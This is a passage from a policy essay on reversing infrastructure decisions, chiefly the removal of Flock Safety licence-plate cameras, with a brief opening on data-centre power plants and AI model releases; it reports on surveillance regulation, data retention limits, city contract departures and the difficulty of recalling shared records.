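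The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for the power supply. When Louisiana's commission votes on 16 December, it can still refuse the seven additional plants for little more than the cost of planning them. Cancelling them after a few years of construction would leave somebody billions of dollars to pay. In the earlier example, waiting made sense only when undoing a project cost nearly as much as the harm it would prevent. A half-paid gas plant with no customer could cost nearly that much to undo, but a hall of five-year-old chips almost certainly would not.

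Data centres can be shut down after they are built, which weakens the case for stopping construction in order to control AI. A government that finds a serious danger in 2030 could still order Hyperion's chips to be shut down, although it might have to compensate the owners, and local electricity customers might be left paying for the gas plants. It could not recall a model that Meta had already released for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama. Blocking construction would prevent such a release only if Meta could not train the same model elsewhere.

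## Surveillance networks: how they are regulated and how far they have been removed

Since the start of 2025, hundreds of American cities and counties have decided to remove licence-plate readers, most of them made by the Atlanta company Flock Safety. No government seems to have tried anything similar with a large working data centre, so the camera networks are a much better test of whether officials can remove infrastructure that people have come to rely on. The location records the cameras produce are harder to deal with. Once another agency has copied them, the city that collected them can't recall the copies, just as a developer can't recall a released AI model.

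### What Flock's cameras record and who can search it

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing car. Software reads the plate and picks out other details, including the make, model, colour and any alterations, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). The records go to a database that Flock runs, where a search works roughly like this:

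1. An officer enters a plate number or a description, along with a reason for the search.
2. The software checks the records of the officer's own agency.
3. It also checks the records of every agency that shares with the officer's, which can mean one neighbouring town or much of the country.
4. The officer gets a list of times and places, and the system logs the search.

*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search one another's Flock data. Flock says that each customer decides what to share. But Michigan Public (2026) reported that many city officials later discovered they had been sharing more than they knew, and that federal agencies such as the Border Patrol had searched their data.

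Police credit the cameras with finding missing people and suspects in violent crimes, including the gunman who killed two students at Brown University in 2025. Officers have also misused the cameras. Rankin and Lauer cite a Washington Post count of nearly 50 officers who faced charges or accusations over unauthorised searches, many of which targeted current or former partners. An inspector general's audit in Los Angeles also alleged that police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

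### New powers for cameras already on the pole

*Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that the town of Bellingham, Massachusetts, is ending its use of Flock cameras. Police chief Kenneth Fitzgerald had told residents that the cameras only read licence plates, but during a criminal investigation officials learned that the cameras came with Free Form, an AI tool that searches video using plain language.

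Cases like Bellingham's are the main reason some people want to regulate the camera network before the AI that analyses its data. A council votes on what a camera can do at the time, but the vendor can later add functions through software without another vote. Flock now lets users search for keywords and people, and the Border Patrol uses AI to look for "suspicious" driving patterns in plate records, according to a privacy advocate quoted by TechSpot (2026). Many of the cameras that supply those records were installed before such tools were available.

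San Diego had a similar experience with another company's equipment. In 2016 its council approved street lights with sensors that were supposed to save energy and count traffic. The lights also had cameras, and in 2018 police began using the video to investigate crimes. Most residents found out the following year.

A rule on a particular AI function has to describe that function, so it may not cover the next one. A limit on how long a city keeps its records, or on who can search them, also restricts functions that nobody has invented yet. If police delete records of drivers' movements after a week, a future AI tool will have only a week of driving to analyse.

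The objection to network rules is that they can be very blunt. A town that takes down its cameras to stop plain-language searches also loses its stolen-car alerts. Chris Skinner, the police chief in Eugene, Oregon, ended the city's contract but said he still supported plate readers and that the problem was the vendor. A rule against one function would better suit someone with Skinner's view, but the city would have to know which functions its cameras had, and Bellingham did not.

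### Votes on buying the equipment

Cities and counties can regulate surveillance technology before they buy it. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first American surveillance purchase law in 2016, and more than 20 cities and counties have followed, often using a model written by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Under a typical law, the police must publish a description of the technology, its cost and the rules for its use. The council then holds a public hearing and votes on the purchase. If the council approves it, the police must report each year on how they used the technology.

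The ACLU's model also requires a new vote before police use existing equipment in a way the council hasn't approved. This would cover a software update like Free Form, but only if somebody noticed it.

Without such a law, a purchase can attract little attention. The digital rights group EFF (2025) describes how contracts end up on consent agendas, the lists of routine items that a council approves in a single vote. Vendors also use group purchasing agreements to avoid competitive bidding. The backlash against Flock has led more cities to require a vote. El Paso, Texas, shut down its 150 cameras in September 2026 and barred city officials from installing more without council approval. In July, the board that oversees the Los Angeles police decided to require public input and a vote for any new plate-reader contract.

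### Bans on facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its agencies from using facial recognition. Boston and several others followed, and in 2020 Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses that serve the public. These bans generally leave the cameras in place, so they cost little to introduce, but police can break them without installing anything. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking other police forces to run searches for them.

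The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for all its member states. It forbids police to use AI to identify people live, from a distance, in places open to the public. "Live" includes a short delay, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. There are three exceptions:

- searching for victims of certain crimes, such as kidnapping, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack
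- finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder

A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law. Each use then normally needs approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It doesn't cover searches of recorded video, which the act allows under stricter controls for "high-risk" AI. Those controls were due in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027. For now, the act restricts a live search of a crowd much more than a search of the same footage the next day, though data protection law still applies to both.

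### Limits on storing and sharing records

States differ in how long they let police keep license plate records. Virginia's limit is generally 21 days. New Hampshire requires police to delete a record within three minutes unless it matches a car they are looking for. Flock's default was 30 days until August 2026, when the company announced a cut to seven.

Suppose a town's cameras record 100,000 cars a day. This is how many records it would hold at any time:

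| Time limit | Records held |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,000,000 |
| 21 days | 2,100,000 |
| 7 days | 700,000 |
| 3 minutes | About 200 |

The first three limits let police look up where a car has been, while the last only lets them know when a wanted car drives past. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) calls the seven-day default the most consequential of Flock's changes, but notes that it is optional. Police can also keep records for longer as evidence in a case.

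Flock is making some other safeguards mandatory by 1 January. Officers will have to enter a case number before they search, and software will lock out anyone whose searches look abnormal. Cities will also be able to block outside searches for certain offences, including immigration offences. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm suing two cities over plate readers, dismissed the package as "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for. Frommer wants them to get a warrant from a judge. Audits can catch some abuse, though. Police in Savannah, Georgia, used an optional version of Flock's audit tool to uncover misuse of the cameras, and six employees lost their jobs.

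California and Illinois limit which outside agencies can receive license plate data, but such laws are hard to enforce when the sharing happens on a vendor's computers, because an illegal search can then go ahead without a local officer's approval. An Illinois state audit found that Flock had broken the law by letting US Customs and Border Protection search the state's data. City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025) adds that Flock had admitted to running a trial with federal users without the separate permissions needed to keep it within local law.

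A city can also put limits in its contract with a surveillance vendor. Arlington Heights, Illinois, let its agreement with Flock lapse while it negotiated a new one with penalties for unauthorised use, and it kept its cameras, according to Arlington Cardinal's *Arlington Heights, Flock Safety Agree to First Flock Camera System Contract* (2026).

### How many places have left

Several organisations count the departures from Flock, and they count different things.

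The *Flock Termination Tracker*, kept by Secure Justice, a California group that opposes mass surveillance, lists 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and August 2026. Ninety of them left in August 2026, four times as many as in July. The count includes suspensions as well as terminations and decisions not to renew, so some of these places may start using their cameras again.

The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 cancellations by 22 October. Its list starts in January 2025 and covers plate readers from every maker, but leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. Its total is higher than Secure Justice's despite the stricter definition, probably because it includes the busy weeks of September and October. Newburgh, New York, appears in the list twice, and a few of the places listed cancelled before they had installed any cameras.

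A Flock spokesperson said that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, according to TechSpot. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, gave a lower ratio, seven to one, in MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026). The company has not said how many customers it has added.

Secure Justice counted 165 departures in roughly the first eight months of 2026. If Flock had signed ten new communities for each departure, it would have added 1,650 in that time, about a third of the 5,000 or so that it says use its products. That would be remarkable growth during a scandal. The ten-to-one ratio is easier to believe if Flock counts only contracts that ran out, because it may not count early terminations as "non-renewals". Early terminations make up 21 of the 30 entries for October in the Institute for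 Justice's database.

However, Flock was almost certainly still growing in the summer. It had about 90,000 cameras in December 2025, according to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*, and over 120,000 by August, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Even if all 284 governments in the October count had been Flock customers, they would have made up less than 6% of the communities it serves.

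More recent signs are worse for Flock. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its Flock cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA. In December the site also reported layoffs at Flock, in *Flock Layoffs, Axon’s Growth* (2026).

A count of contracts also does not reliably show how many cameras have been removed. El Paso's 150 cameras count as one departure, as do the 33 in Tempe, Arizona. The October total includes Richmond, Virginia, although its contract runs until July 2027.

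### How Texas and Florida used money and land

On 28 August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, blocked state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune reported that a state agency had secretly taken $30 million from a car insurance tax to pay for them. On 31 August, Florida's transport department barred all licence plate readers from state highways. The state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had said a few days earlier that he did not want "a digital AI surveillance state", according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

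Neither Texas nor Florida banned plate readers outright. A Texas city can still pay for cameras itself, and a Florida city can still put them on its own streets. But the effects went well beyond state-funded cameras and state roads. Plano, Texas, turned off its cameras, and Stephens County cancelled a planned installation. In Florida, Panama City and Live Oak ended their contracts, and several sheriffs stopped using Flock altogether.

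Like the facility rules for data centres, these measures control the money and land that a network needs but do not regulate its software. They worked much faster than most data centre rules, partly because plate readers are easy to give up. Florida's rule is harder to evade than the Texas one because it applies to every maker. But each depends on its state's governor, and a successor could reverse it as quickly as President Trump reversed Biden's orders on AI.

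### Getting the cameras down

Evanston, Illinois, shut off its 19 Flock cameras on 26 August 2025, after the state audit, and gave 30 days' notice that it was ending the contract. By 8 September Flock had taken down 15 of the 18 cameras at fixed locations, but by 23 September it had put all 15 back, apparently without permission.

The city ordered Flock to remove the cameras again, and workers covered them with black plastic in the meantime. Flock said that the cameras were inactive and that it would take them down, but it did not explain to the local paper why it had reinstalled them, according to Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*.

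Verona, Wisconsin, took weeks to get just three Flock cameras removed. After the council voted not to renew the contract, staff asked Flock several times to take the cameras down, and Flock told them not to do it themselves. A Flock employee wasn't sure whether the company could disable the cameras remotely, and a work order scheduled them for maintenance instead of removal. Verona covered the cameras with rubbish bags until Flock came. 404 Media obtained the emails, and its article *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* reports that Flock attributed the confusion to the city letting the contract expire rather than cancelling it early.

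Other cities had similar trouble:

- **Cambridge, Massachusetts:** The city removed 16 cameras in October 2025. A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more because nobody had cancelled an old work order.
- **Eugene, Oregon:** The city told Flock to turn off all 57 cameras in October 2025. In December a resident noticed on a public website that at least one was still recording.
- **Grass Valley, California:** Police removed their cameras in 2026 and later found that Flock had put them back. The company's automated systems were allegedly to blame, according to TechRadar's *Flock’s controversial cameras were removed from this Californian city over privacy concerns*.

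Some of this looks more like carelessness than defiance. Flock itself told Cambridge about the two new cameras, and one of its lobbyists said nobody had accessed any data from them. But Grass Valley's cameras went back up about a year after Evanston's, so Flock had plenty of time to fix its procedures.

The cities' difficulties came mostly from their contracts. Cities usually rent the cameras, so they may have no clear right to take them down. A resident of Eugene pointed out that the city could not switch them off itself. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* that by November 2026 some police departments had stopped waiting and were unplugging or removing the cameras themselves.

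These delays lasted weeks or months, and covering the cameras with plastic bags was enough to deal with some of them. Renting also made the cameras cheap to give up, and an official in Itasca County, Minnesota, called them "easy money to cut". At roughly $3,000 a year per camera, a common price, El Paso's 150 cameras would cost $450,000 a year. When the city stops renting, it has no construction debt to pay off, as it might with a power plant.

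### What stays behind

**Copied records.** Suppose Tempe's 33 cameras each recorded 5,000 cars a day for two years, producing about 120 million records. On the day the city left the network, its own database would hold only the last 30 days, or about 5 million records. The city could have those deleted, as South Windsor, Connecticut, voted to do. But if outside agencies had saved one record in 10,000, they would still have 12,000, and the city might not know which ones.

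**Rights to the data.** Flock's standard terms give it a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" licence to use data it has anonymised to improve its products, according to Fortune (2026). Anonymised data poses less privacy risk than the original records, but the licence outlasts the contract, and a city can't remove its pictures from software that Flock has already trained on them. Boston's police demanded changes to the user agreement so they could restrict sharing. Los Angeles decided in July not to renew its contract on terms that it believed gave Flock ownership of the data, though talks continued.

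Shops, homeowners' associations and neighbouring governments can keep their Flock cameras after a city has removed its own. The city of Newburgh voted to stop using Flock, but the separate town of Newburgh next door still uses it.

Denver and Longmont, Colorado, replaced Flock with competitors such as Axon, a company best known for police body cameras. "You're just replacing one color of camera for another," Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told NPR. Switching can even increase surveillance. Axon sells Fusus, a system that combines live video from public and private cameras, according to 48 Hills. But Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's cameras when it cancelled Flock's, and Tempe won't hire another company, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026).

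### When a network loses members

Arthur's point that each new user can make a technology more valuable to the next also works in reverse. Richmond's mayor decided not to renew partly because the cameras had become "less useful" as other local governments stopped using them.

Suppose a car drives through ten towns, and each town's cameras have a 50% chance of recording it. If all ten share their data, police have a 99.9% chance of finding the car at least once, and can expect to find it in five towns. If seven towns stop sharing, the chance of at least one sighting is still 87.5%, but the expected number falls to 1.5. Police could probably still learn that a suspect had been in the area, but they could no longer follow most of the journey.

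When towns leave the network, they therefore protect drivers from being followed long before they stop police from finding a car at all. That should please people who worry mainly about tracking. Each departure also gives the remaining towns another reason to leave, unless their police switch to a competitor whose network is growing.

### A register that Britain destroyed

Britain has removed a surveillance database completely. A 2006 law created the National Identity Register, which was to hold the names, addresses, photographs and fingerprints of most adults and support a national identity card. The government that took office in May 2010 promised to scrap the register, and Parliament passed the necessary law that December. The cards stopped being valid a month later, and in February 2011 officials destroyed the hard drives that held the register, with a minister feeding some of them into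 an industrial shredder.

By the time of the reversal, the government had spent more than £250 million on the scheme, and people who had paid £30 for a card got no refund. But only about 15,000 of more than 60 million people had cards, and few organisations depended on them. The government also controlled the database, so it could destroy it without a vendor's permission.

If the election had come ten years later, banks and employers might have built their identity checks around the register, and many agencies might have copied its data. Britain is therefore good evidence that a government can undo such a system early, but weak evidence that it could do so later. The decision also did not settle the question for good, as another government announced a new digital identity scheme in September 2025.

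### A ban that New Orleans reversed

In December 2020, New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition. In July 2022, after violent crime rose, the city council voted to let them use it again to identify suspects in violent crimes.

The new rules still didn't allow police to scan crowds for wanted people. But in May 2025 The Washington Post reported that officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a private camera network with facial recognition software connected to more than 200 cameras. The police department had paused the alerts a few weeks before the story appeared.

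Because the cameras had stayed in place, the council could bring back facial recognition with just a vote, and the police could go further than the council allowed with only the help of a private group that had the right software. If the city had removed its cameras in 2020, bringing them back would have taken money and time, though Project NOLA's cameras would still have been on private buildings.

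### What to settle before installation

Of the five kinds of difficulty in undoing infrastructure, the informational kind matters most for a camera network, because a city can't recall records it has already shared. Removing the cameras takes weeks or months and costs little. Many councils have voted unanimously to remove them, and even the police often agree. A city can also stop sharing new records by changing a setting, provided it knows what the setting does.

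The number of cameras is therefore a poor reason to hurry. A town that installs 20 cameras and later decides it wanted five can take down the other 15. Under the earlier test, a reversal cost of a few thousand dollars per camera is probably too low to justify waiting.

The rules on data are much more urgent because, before the first camera starts recording, a town has to decide how long to keep its records, who can search them and what the vendor can do with them. It should also get the right to switch off and remove the cameras itself, which would have saved Evanston and Verona a lot of trouble.

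A town that wants to try plate readers could begin with New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping records and allow no outside searches. Police would get alerts about wanted cars but couldn't look up where a car had been last week, so the system would be much less useful to detectives. If the town later gave up the readers, hardly any records of ordinary drivers would be left.
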